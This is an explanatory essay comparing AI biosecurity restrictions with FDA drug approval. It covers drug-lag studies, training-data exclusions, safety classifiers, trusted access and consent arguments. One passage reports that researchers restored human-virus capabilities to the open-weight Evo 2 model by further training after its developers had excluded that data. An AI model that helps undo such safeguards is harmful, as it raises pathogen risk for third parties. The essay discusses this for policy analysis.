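# How Biosecurity Restrictions on AI Differ from Drug Approval Regulation

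## How drug approval works and how biological AI is restricted

Biosecurity restrictions on artificial intelligence are meant to keep AI systems from helping people make or spread dangerous pathogens. Some change what a model can do, some limit who may use it, and others would limit the data that developers can train it on. Much of the knowledge that goes into a biological weapon also goes into vaccines and medicines, so these restrictions can block or slow legitimate research. Economists have long argued that a strict drug regulator causes uncounted deaths, because patients die while useful medicines wait for approval. Critics of restrictions on biological AI make much the same argument about research. How well the argument applies depends on how similar the two systems are, and they start from opposite defaults.

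### The path of a drug

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the company, rather than the FDA, generally tests the drug. The company then sends the evidence to the FDA, where a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists reviews it.

A company developing a drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals to learn how it works and whether it is likely to be toxic to people. It then applies to the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, submitting the animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials. The FDA has 30 days to review the application. It can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trials, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified, though holds are rare. Human trials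 follow in three phases, with a fourth after the drug is on sale. The figures below come from *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers look for | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs that the drug works | About 33% |
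| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits patients, rarer side effects | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety in ordinary use | |

Taken together, these shares mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. If a drug does, the company files for approval, and the FDA aims to act within ten months, or six if the drug would be a significant improvement on existing treatment. The trials and review together take between two and nearly eight years, not counting the animal work or any gaps between phases.

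The FDA approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for its intended patients. Reviewers may therefore accept serious risks in a drug for a fatal illness with no other treatment, but reject the same risks in a drug for a mild illness. The agency used to expect two well-designed trials in most cases. In February 2026, its commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that one such trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. Congress had allowed this since 1997, according to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

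Drugs for serious diseases can also take a faster route, called accelerated approval, which dates from 1992. The company first shows that the drug affects a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and then proves the benefit itself after the drug is on sale. Many HIV drugs reached patients this way. If the later trials fail, the FDA may withdraw its approval.

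The FDA continues to monitor every drug after approval because a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000. It collects reports of adverse events and inspects factories, and it can change a drug's label or take the drug off the market.

### Testing joined to a veto

Congress gave the FDA these powers in response to drug disasters. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid strep medicine that its laboratory had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models before release, describes the laws that followed. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. After thalidomide caused birth defects,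 mostly abroad, a 1962 law extended the period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

The strep medicine was a harmful release, the mistake of letting through something that does more harm than good. A regulator can also make the opposite mistake, a harmful delay, by holding back something that would have done more good than harm. Requiring another trial makes a harmful release less likely, but it also delays every good drug.

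Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this sort of system "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?*. By their definition, the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Both parts of the definition are necessary because a government can require companies to test and report the results without having the power to stop a release, or restrict entry to a market without requiring any experiments.

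Joining the two changes how firms behave. The FDA's standard for release is usually higher than the firm's own, so the firm runs more experiments than it otherwise would. The firm also expects to submit other molecules later, and newer drugs tend to earn more than old ones, so it has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. Carpenter and Ezell add that the main burden of the system comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. The timings above support this, since a reviewer who worked twice as fast would save a few months of a process that can take most of a decade.

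The FDA is the best-known example, but the European Medicines Agency and dozens of national regulators work similarly. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this model fits the most advanced AI poorly in several ways.

### What developers hold back

"Biological AI" covers two kinds of system. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can search the scientific literature, talk a user through a laboratory protocol and help when an experiment goes wrong. Specialised models learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, and can predict a mutation's effects or propose new sequences. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats chatbots' help to inexperienced people as the most immediate misuse risk and AI-assisted design of pathogens as the gravest long-term one.

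Both kinds are dual-use, meaning people can use them for beneficial and harmful ends, often by the same steps. A model that predicts which variants of a virus will escape immunity is useful to a vaccine designer, but it would also be useful to someone who wanted a virus to evade immunity.

The danger of an AI system depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with it than with other available resources, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable colleague. A chatbot that repeats an alarming paragraph from a textbook gives very little uplift. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, which proposes a review of risks and benefits before a developer builds a risky model, classifies most specialised models built so far as posing no substantial risk.

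For the systems that do cause concern, the earliest place to intervene is the training data. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left out viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which learned from about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both omissions were voluntary and made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. But the effect was not permanent. When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting human-virus sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

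They could do this because Evo 2 has open weights, meaning its developers published the model's parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. Withholding the weights is therefore itself a restriction. A developer that withholds them offers a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can change it or switch it off. OpenAI and Anthropic do this voluntarily with their flagship models, for both commercial and safety reasons.

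A company that hosts its model can apply further controls, because every request passes through its machines. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks requests or answers in a restricted area, such as work on dangerous viruses. It sometimes blocks a harmless request, which is called a false positive. Some companies use a fallback, which passes a blocked request to a less capable model so that the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable. Under trusted access, a company gives vetted people or organisations capabilities that it withholds from the public. Companies design and run all of these controls themselves, mostly voluntarily in the United States. The Belfer Center objects that such safeguards follow no common standard and could be weakened by competitive pressure.

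In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, published a framework for specialised tools, which often come from university laboratories. The framework would match access to each tool's risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) pairs it with "Biological data governance in an age of AI", a policy paper in *Science* that proposes involving governments.

That paper, published on 6 February 2026, proposes access rules for sensitive pathogen data, modelled on the rules that already protect health records. It would leave most biological data open and restrict only "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", as quoted by Newsmax. The limit to new data matters because data already on the internet cannot be recalled. Co-author Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that legitimate researchers should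 have access, but that scientists should not post such data where no one can track who downloads it.

Bloomfield and colleagues, including Pannu, set out how the rules might work in practice. They sort biological data into five levels. The first covers the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions. The second covers general sequence and structure data for viruses that infect eukaryotes. The third covers data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics, and the fourth covers data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment. The fifth covers data on variants more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than anything known in nature. For the most sensitive levels, researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment and take away only checked results. The restrictions would lift for a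 pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their levels, which are based on the assumption that a model needs data on what viral sequences do, and not just the sequences, to become dangerous. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if that approach turns out to work generally, the scheme will need revising.

### What governments require

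The United States has no comprehensive federal law governing AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms, though several states have passed their own laws. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, this was testing without a veto. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

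Trump signed his own order on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to set up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on models does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release, and it does not mention biology.

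The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers biological risks. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, covering biosecurity, chemical threats and cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They also promised an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a review by a board committee. Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism; Trump called it "morally binding". At a later meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for the board review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met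 with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, do not believe that the federal system is voluntary and call it a licensing system in disguise. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration invoked export controls that shut out foreign nationals, and Anthropic took the models offline for weeks. Cato has a point, because the episode shows that the government can stop a release when it wants to. But this is still very different from FDA approval. By Cato's own account, nobody knew what made the models too dangerous or what would have made them safe enough, so the government had something like a veto without the required testing that would tell a company how to satisfy it.

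Controls on the physical side of biology also have gaps. Anyone who wants to turn a designed sequence into a virus needs DNA, which many people buy from companies that make it to order. American rules on screening these orders apply to federally funded research but, as the Belfer Center points out, do not bind every private supplier.

The European Union requires more of developers. Its AI Act provides for checking high-risk systems against set standards before companies deploy them. Carpenter and Ezell cite these checks as a barrier to entry distinct from approval regulation. The Act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require a regulator's approval before release. Britain has no statute on frontier models, but its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them by agreement with the companies.

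By law, a drug maker must show a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. An AI company usually decides for itself when to release a model and restricts certain uses of it.

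## The drug lag argument and the assumptions it rests on

Suppose a drug saves 10,000 lives a year, and the regulator takes two years longer than necessary to approve it. By the time the drug goes on sale, 20,000 people who could have lived have died. Economists call this delay, and the harm it causes, the drug lag.

The sum leaves out the fact that doctors rarely prescribe a new drug to everyone who needs it in its first week, and that many patients have an older treatment that works nearly as well. The bigger problem is that it starts from a drug now known to work. Two years earlier the company had only a candidate, and most candidates that reach phase 3 fail there. If the drug were one of four such candidates and the other three were useless, selling all four immediately would still save lives overall, unless those three together caused more than 10,000 deaths a year through side effects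 or by drawing patients away from better treatment. The argument can still hold despite this uncertainty, but anyone making it needs to estimate the harm from selling drugs early as well as the harm from delay.

Regulation can also keep a drug from being developed. If a company drops the lifesaving drug because trials cost too much, 10,000 people die each year until somebody else develops it, and there is no approval date from which to measure the delay. Researchers have tried to measure both kinds of loss.

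### Britain against the United States

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that reached patients in the two countries between 1962 and 1971. Britain had looser rules. Until 1971, companies there submitted drugs to a safety committee voluntarily, though nearly all did, and the committee mostly left doctors to judge how well a drug worked. Wardell counted 180 new drugs across nine areas of medicine. Fourteen reached both countries in the same year, and the rest divided as follows.

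| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that reached both countries, but this one first | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
| Drugs on sale only in this country at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

The gap was widest in drugs for the heart, lungs and stomach. The United States was the 51st country to get rifampin, one of the least toxic effective tuberculosis drugs, and the 56th to get cromolyn, which prevents asthma attacks. Each of the two countries had a similar number of cancer drugs that the other lacked, and none of these drugs stood out as especially good or bad.

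These figures show which drugs patients could get, but not how many patients benefited. Hardly anyone had measured that, so Wardell made a rough estimate for sleeping pills. Britain approved a benzodiazepine sleeping pill five years before the United States did, and it was much safer in an overdose than the older barbiturates. Extrapolating from reports of accidental poisonings, he calculated that sedatives and sleeping pills killed at least 3,700 Americans over those five years. Judging by how quickly New Zealand's doctors had switched, he thought the newer pills could have prevented a third of such deaths, or about 1,200. He pointed out that a new drug that killed on anything like that scale would count as a major disaster. But New Zealand's National Poisons Centre had urged doctors to switch, so his estimate assumes that American doctors would have received similar encouragement.

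The comparison's main weakness is that it treats getting a drug earlier as a better outcome. Wardell counted Britain's four-year lead with clofibrate, a cholesterol drug, as a medical advantage, provided that the drug prevented vascular disease. In 1978 a large trial for the World Health Organization reported more deaths among men taking clofibrate than among those taking a placebo. British patients also suffered more side effects from new drugs because Britain had more new drugs. Wardell still concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

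*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the American lag averaged 1.9 years in both halves of the decade from 1978, with British patients getting respiratory drugs 5.1 years sooner. According to *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of the literature, most studies found long delays in the United States, Sweden and Norway, and the shortest in Britain and West Germany. It is hard to tell from such comparisons whether a drug arrived late because the regulator was slow or because the company chose to launch elsewhere first. The American lag has since largely disappeared, and many new drugs now reach American patients first.

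### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether American patients were better off after the 1962 law required proof of effectiveness. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that no one had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

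To account for other possible causes of the fall, Peltzman built a statistical model from data for the years before the law. It used the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs to predict the number of new drugs each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the earlier pattern had continued. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall, around 25 drugs a year, to the law.

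Losing 25 drugs a year would matter little if they were useless. Senator Estes Kefauver, who gave the law his name, believed that companies were using exaggerated claims to sell minor variants of old drugs at high prices. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been fooled, they would have found out from experience and stopped prescribing the drugs. He compared demand one year after a drug's introduction with demand three years later. New drugs from 1960–62 held 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories at both points, and their prices fell only slightly relative to those of older drugs. He estimated that buyers wasted $0.4 million on ineffective drugs in the first year after introduction, and gained $43 million in value beyond what they paid.

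Counting the later years as well, Peltzman estimated that the law had a net cost of $330–400 million a year, roughly equal to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. In related work, he estimated that a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have killed 13,000 people in the United States.

Peltzman also checked whether experts had been harder to fool than ordinary doctors. One year after their introduction, drugs introduced before the law made up 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals, but only 5.6% inside them. If the experts in hospitals knew better, the share outside should have moved towards the hospital figure. Instead, the hospital share had doubled to nearly 12% by the fourth year. Evaluations by the American Medical Association gave the law more support. Peltzman put eight of 80 drugs from 1960–62 in the group that the evaluators considered ineffective or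 unproven, compared with two of 94 from 1964–70. The share fell from 10% to 2%, though the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the drop.

A weak point in his case is that it measures a drug's value by its sales. Steady sales show that doctors still believe in a drug, but patients often get better after taking something useless, and a doctor who sees this has a reason to prescribe the drug again.

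The model may also overestimate the law's effect. Britain is a rough check because its companies faced many of the same scientific problems without the new American rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new American drugs fell by 54% relative to the British number, whereas the model implies that the law alone cut the American number by 66%. Peltzman replied that British companies also sold to Americans, so the law would have discouraged some British drugs too. That is plausible, but it makes the law's effect hard to separate from the effect of the scientific problems.

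The paper also leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman discussed in a longer study. The $330–400 million figure therefore comes from weighing lost drugs against wasted money, and excludes any deaths or injuries the law prevented. This is a large omission for a law that Congress passed after thalidomide.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) takes the argument further, claiming that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". It relies on comparisons between the periods before and after 1962, comparisons between countries, and "off-label" prescribing, where doctors lawfully use a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Off-label use shows that medicine can function without official approval for every purpose. But those drugs have already passed the FDA's safety tests for some other purpose, so their off-label use is weaker evidence of what would happen without any testing.

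*Peltzman Revisited* adds a harm that the earlier studies missed, which is that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unsafe or ineffective ones outside the FDA's control. It also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because the vaccines helped the wider economy as well as people's health.

### Paying for faster review

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The agency hired more reviewers and made decisions faster, while companies still had to run much the same trials. The change is therefore a cleaner test of the effects of delay than the 1962 law, which altered several things at once.

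Philipson, Sun and two colleagues estimated that faster review under the policy was worth $18–31 billion to patients and companies combined, and that any loss of safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. Even with the smallest benefit and the largest cost, the benefit exceeds the cost by $1.4 billion. They put the health gain at 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and the loss at no more than 56,000.

They estimated the safety harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, and deliberately attributed more of that harm to faster review than it probably caused. That choice favors critics of faster review, but the estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with a new warning. The result also applies only to the FDA's own review, so it doesn't show whether the agency asks for too many trials.

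### Why regulators are said to lean towards delay

If faster review was so beneficial, the FDA might have been expected to speed up on its own. The usual explanation for why it did not is that officials are blamed for harmful releases but not for harmful delays. A drug that causes birth defects has victims whom journalists can photograph, and its label shows who approved it. Someone who dies waiting for a drug rarely knows that it was on the way. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide in 1960 and later received a medal from President Kennedy, but reviewers do not get medals for approving a good drug six months early.

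Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s. Schmidt could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Pandolfi also claims that harmful delays kill as many as four people for each one that caution saves, and that a three-year delay to beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, may have killed about 30,000 Americans. He shows no calculation for either figure. Schmidt's remark is better evidence because he was describing pressure on his own agency.

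It is also half a century old, and the victims of delay have sometimes been visible. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. Accelerated approval and the review deadlines followed in 1992. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) that the agency moved faster on diseases with better-organised patients and more press coverage. The bias towards delay is probably strongest when people don't know they are waiting, because they are not yet ill or the drug does not yet exist.

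### How strict a trial should be

Chance affects which patients get better, so a trial can make a useless drug look effective or an effective drug look useless. The FDA conventionally accepts about a 2.5% risk that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether this figure should depend on the disease. For each disease, they used data on the death and disability it causes to look for the threshold that minimises the total expected harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones.

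A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Measure a drug's apparent benefit in standard errors, a unit for how far chance typically moves a trial's result. Suppose that a useless drug scores 0 on average and a working drug scores 3. Let R be the harm of approving a useless drug divided by the harm of rejecting a working one, and suppose that half of all candidates work. The threshold that does the least harm overall is then

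z = 1.5 + ln(R) / 3

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the two mistakes are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold falls halfway between the two averages. As rejecting a good drug becomes worse, R shrinks and the threshold drops.

| Harm of approving a useless drug, compared with rejecting a working one | Best threshold | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
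| Four times as bad | 1.96 | 2.5% | 15% |
| Equally bad | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| One tenth as bad | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |

In this example, a fixed 2.5% rule makes sense only if approving a useless drug is about four times as bad as rejecting a working one, and that can't be true for every disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had few treatments, Isakov and his co-authors found that the best rule would allow a roughly one-in-four chance of approving a useless drug. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the best rule would allow a chance of a little over 1%, so the usual rule is slightly too lenient.

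This argument is more careful than the claim that the FDA is too slow, because it can find the agency either too strict or too lenient. It still requires a number for the harm of each kind of mistake. The model also assumes that the mix of good and bad candidates is fixed, although companies might submit more weak drugs if they knew that one in four of them would pass.

### What the delay pays for

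Carpenter, with Zucker and Avorn, has also studied what happens when the FDA hurries. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) examined drugs approved under the deadlines that came with user fees. Approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in that window had several times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and were also more likely to receive a serious new warning. FDA staff disputed the data, and withdrawals are so rare that the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

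This suggests that a deadline can make reviewers decide before they are ready, which is different from giving them the staff to work faster. It does not overturn Philipson and Sun's result, because they had already counted the harm from withdrawn drugs against faster review.

A deeper reply is that a company has little reason to pay for a large trial if it can sell the drug without one. A bad result would ruin sales, and a good one might help competitors with similar products. The regulator's veto forces the company to run the trial. Doctors then learn who benefits, at what dose and with what side effects, so they can prescribe an unfamiliar drug with some confidence. They often can't learn this from ordinary practice. For example, doctors had prescribed clofibrate for years before a trial revealed extra deaths among patients taking it.

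Peltzman considered a similar possibility in a footnote. If doctors had learned to distrust all new drugs, official testing might increase demand for the good ones and encourage companies to develop more. A private tester would struggle to provide this service because everyone would use the results and few would pay. He found no sign of such an increase, at least in the law's first eight years.

The figure of 20,000 lives lost to delay is too high if it counts deaths during the trial that was needed to discover that the drug saves 10,000 people a year. The drug lag includes only delay beyond the time needed to learn that the drug worked, and researchers disagree about how much of that there is.

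### From drugs to AI

Writers on AI have borrowed the argument, usually without the estimates. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave a sympathetic version in *The costs of caution* (2023). She argued that anyone who expects humanity to cure cancer by 2200 should expect AI systems that can do researchers' work to bring the cure much sooner, so slowing AI down would lead to more deaths. She also takes the dangers of AI seriously, and wants the people who worry about them to weigh those deaths.

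The investor Marc Andreessen uses stronger language in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), claiming that any slowing of AI will cost lives and calling deaths that a blocked AI system could have prevented "a form of murder". He includes pandemics among the causes of death that AI could help fix. Like Piper, he writes about biology mainly as a source of cures.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* draws on the drug literature. It responds to Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like a drug. The essay's main example is propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. It says the agency then waited until 1978 to approve the drug for high blood pressure and angina, and that delays in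 approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

The essay's account of propranolol is slightly inaccurate. The FDA approved the drug for angina in 1973, but doctors could prescribe it off-label from 1968, though this could count against them in a malpractice case. Any estimate of deaths from the delay has to allow for patients who got the drug off-label. The essay also cites the 10 to 15 years from a drug's discovery to its approval as evidence of how long delays can be, but much of that time is spent on research that a company would have to do under any rules.

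Its argument about AI is stronger than its historical argument. A drug treats one disease or a few, whereas a general-purpose model can read scans, help find drugs and detect fraud, so delaying it would delay all of these uses. Many models are also obsolete within 10 to 15 months, so a review as long as the FDA's could take longer than the model stays useful.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* admits that models have "some dangerous uses", but it addresses only cyberattack, for which it would give defenders early access. It does not mention pathogens. The Cato Institute's criticism of White House vetting does not discuss biology either. Cato is worried about political favouritism, which would be a problem even if vetting never delayed a patient's treatment.

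Extending the argument to biological AI takes a few more steps. A safety classifier blocks a virologist's harmless question, her project loses some weeks, and a vaccine arrives later than it could have. The deaths are then calculated the same way as for FDA delays: if the vaccine saves 10,000 lives a year, each lost week means about 190 more deaths.

### Six assumptions

The calculation can show that a restriction is too strict only if six assumptions are at least roughly true. Most of them hold well enough for drugs that economists argue mainly about the amounts.

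1. The people at risk are the people who may gain, and they consent. A cancer patient who takes a new drug gets both its benefits and its side effects. Critics can therefore accuse the FDA of overruling a choice that belonged to the patient. They could not say the same if the harm fell on third parties, people who bear a risk without using the product or agreeing to it, as it would with an engineered virus.

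2. The harm of a bad approval is bounded, and someone can estimate it. Philipson and Sun could put a ceiling on the safety cost because a dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it. The threshold model needs a value for R, which is hard to supply if a single mistake might start a pandemic.

3. A mistake can be undone. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the company can stop selling it and doctors can stop prescribing it, so early approval risks the harm done before anyone notices. A developer can switch off a hosted model too, but it cannot recall published weights.

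4. Tests can measure both errors. A trial shows how many patients a drug helps and how many it hurts, often in the same few thousand people. Without figures for both, nobody can say whether the FDA's threshold is too high or too low. A misuse test has to predict what a malicious person would do with a model, and it does not count the cures that a restriction prevents.

5. The person who decides takes the blame for harm but not for delay. This is what allows critics to assume that the FDA errs towards caution, and to treat almost any loosening as an improvement. An AI company that blocks too many requests annoys paying customers, who can complain or leave.

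6. The restriction withholds the product from everyone. The full 20,000 deaths follow only if no patient can get the drug, or anything as good, for two years. A blocked request to an AI system may leave a researcher with a weaker model, a textbook or a trusted-access programme, and the loss is then only the difference between that substitute and the answer she wanted.

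## Consent and harm to third parties

A cancer patient who understands the odds can decide whether to accept the risks of an experimental drug for a chance of a cure. Someone who catches an engineered virus from a stranger on a train never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from the AI system that helped make the virus. Critics of the FDA usually assume that the people who bear a drug's risks are also the ones who may benefit, and that they consent. Of two common arguments against drug regulation, only one depends heavily on that assumption.

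### Freedom and body counts

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to other people. Under this rule, known as the harm principle, protecting a patient from her own choices does not justify banning a drug.

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan develops this idea in *Pharmaceutical Freedom*. She starts from informed consent, the rule that doctors may not treat a competent adult who refuses. Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, retells her example of two people with diabetes. Frida's doctor recommends insulin, but she would rather rely on diet and exercise, and the law lets her. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but Karl knows he won't keep it up and wants insulin. No pharmacist will sell it to him without a prescription. Both are making a risky choice about their own bodies, so Flanigan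 thinks anyone who respects Frida's choice must respect Karl's. She would keep the FDA as a body that tests drugs and publishes the results, but take away its power to stop a sale, even of an untested drug.

Flanigan gives three reasons for letting patients decide in *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017). Respecting their choices builds trust in doctors, which tends to improve health. Patients usually know best how a treatment fits the rest of their lives. The most important reason, in her view, is that people have rights over their own bodies even when they choose badly. Roberts explains that the appeal to rights depends less on evidence than the other two reasons. If doctors became reliably better than patients at judging what was good for patients, the argument from patients' knowledge would fail, but patients would still have the right to choose. He adds that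 even this right would become hard to defend if it led to catastrophe for large numbers of people.

The economists who measured the drug lag mostly compared the harm to patients from delaying drugs with the harm from approving unsafe ones, without considering who should make the choice. On this view, a regulator's caution is a mistake if it kills more people than it saves, even if every patient is happy to let the regulator decide.

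Writers on the drug lag often treat these arguments as one, because they support the same conclusion for most drugs. Andreessen does the same for AI when he makes a charge of murder. He objects to the number of lives lost, but murder is a wrong that one person does to another. The arguments support different conclusions when the harm falls on strangers.

The autonomy argument:

1. A competent adult may take risks with her own body.
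2. The risks of a new drug fall on the adult who takes it.
3. So the regulator may warn her but may not stop her.

The welfare argument:

1. Other things being equal, the better rule is the one under which fewer people die.
2. Strict approval prevents some deaths and causes others through delay.
3. So if it causes more than it prevents, a looser rule would be better.

The autonomy argument for access to drugs does not justify access to biological AI, because the gravest risk falls on people who never used the system. Mill allows the state to prevent harm to others, and Flanigan accepts this limit on the rights she defends. Even if every user of a model signed a form accepting all the risks, they could not consent on behalf of the other people it might harm.

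The welfare argument still applies because it does not depend on who bears the risk. It counts strangers killed by a virus together with patients who die waiting for a drug. Its conclusion may change, though, because the count now includes everyone a pathogen could reach. The harm is also harder to measure. Peltzman could use sales to judge new drugs, but the victims of an engineered virus are not customers, so sales data cannot be used to estimate the harm to them.

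The autonomy argument still has some force. A virologist who wants to make a vaccine threatens nobody, and a safety classifier that blocks her restricts an innocent person because somebody else might misuse the same answer. Mill addressed this problem in discussing the sale of poisons, which people bought for useful purposes as well as for murder, so any restriction aimed at murderers would also affect everyone else. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred that the seller record the buyer's name and address, the amount and the stated purpose. Trusted access to an AI model works on a similar principle. On Mill's reasoning, the virologist cannot demand an unrestricted model, but she can object if a lighter restriction would protect strangers just as well.

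### Drug law also protects outsiders

Even for drugs, the first assumption is only roughly true. Antibiotics are the standard exception, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. In Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017), the bioethicist Craig Klugman argued against Flanigan by citing both antibiotic resistance and drivers who kill people while on drugs. His antibiotic example was patients who stop a course early. Many specialists now doubt that stopping early breeds resistance, so unnecessary prescriptions would have been a better example.

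Flanigan agrees that the state may regulate antibiotics. Kianpour (2022), in *It Only Affects Me*, argues that this concession extends further than she might like. If varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, also made some of them aggressive enough to endanger others, the same reasoning would permit restrictions on it, and on alcohol too. He distinguishes harms from wrongs. Falling down the stairs is a harm, but being pushed down them is also a wrong. Kianpour also mentions an existing rule that burdens innocent buyers. Because pseudoephedrine is used to make methamphetamine, Americans must show identification to buy decongestants that contain it, and can buy only a limited amount each month.

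Other drug rules protect children before they are born. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that women taking it used contraception and had regular pregnancy tests. It has similar rules for isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes severe birth defects. A woman cannot opt out of these rules by accepting the risk, because much of it falls on the child.

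Because of opioid painkillers, the FDA has had to consider people other than the patient on a much larger scale. More than 33,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 2015, and prescription opioids were involved in nearly half of those deaths. According to that year's federal survey on drug use, an estimated 12.5 million people had misused a prescription painkiller. About 54% got their most recent one from a friend or relative, 36% from a health-care provider, and only 5% from a dealer. An ordinary trial can detect little diversion, the movement of legal drugs to people without a prescription, because it follows only the patients.

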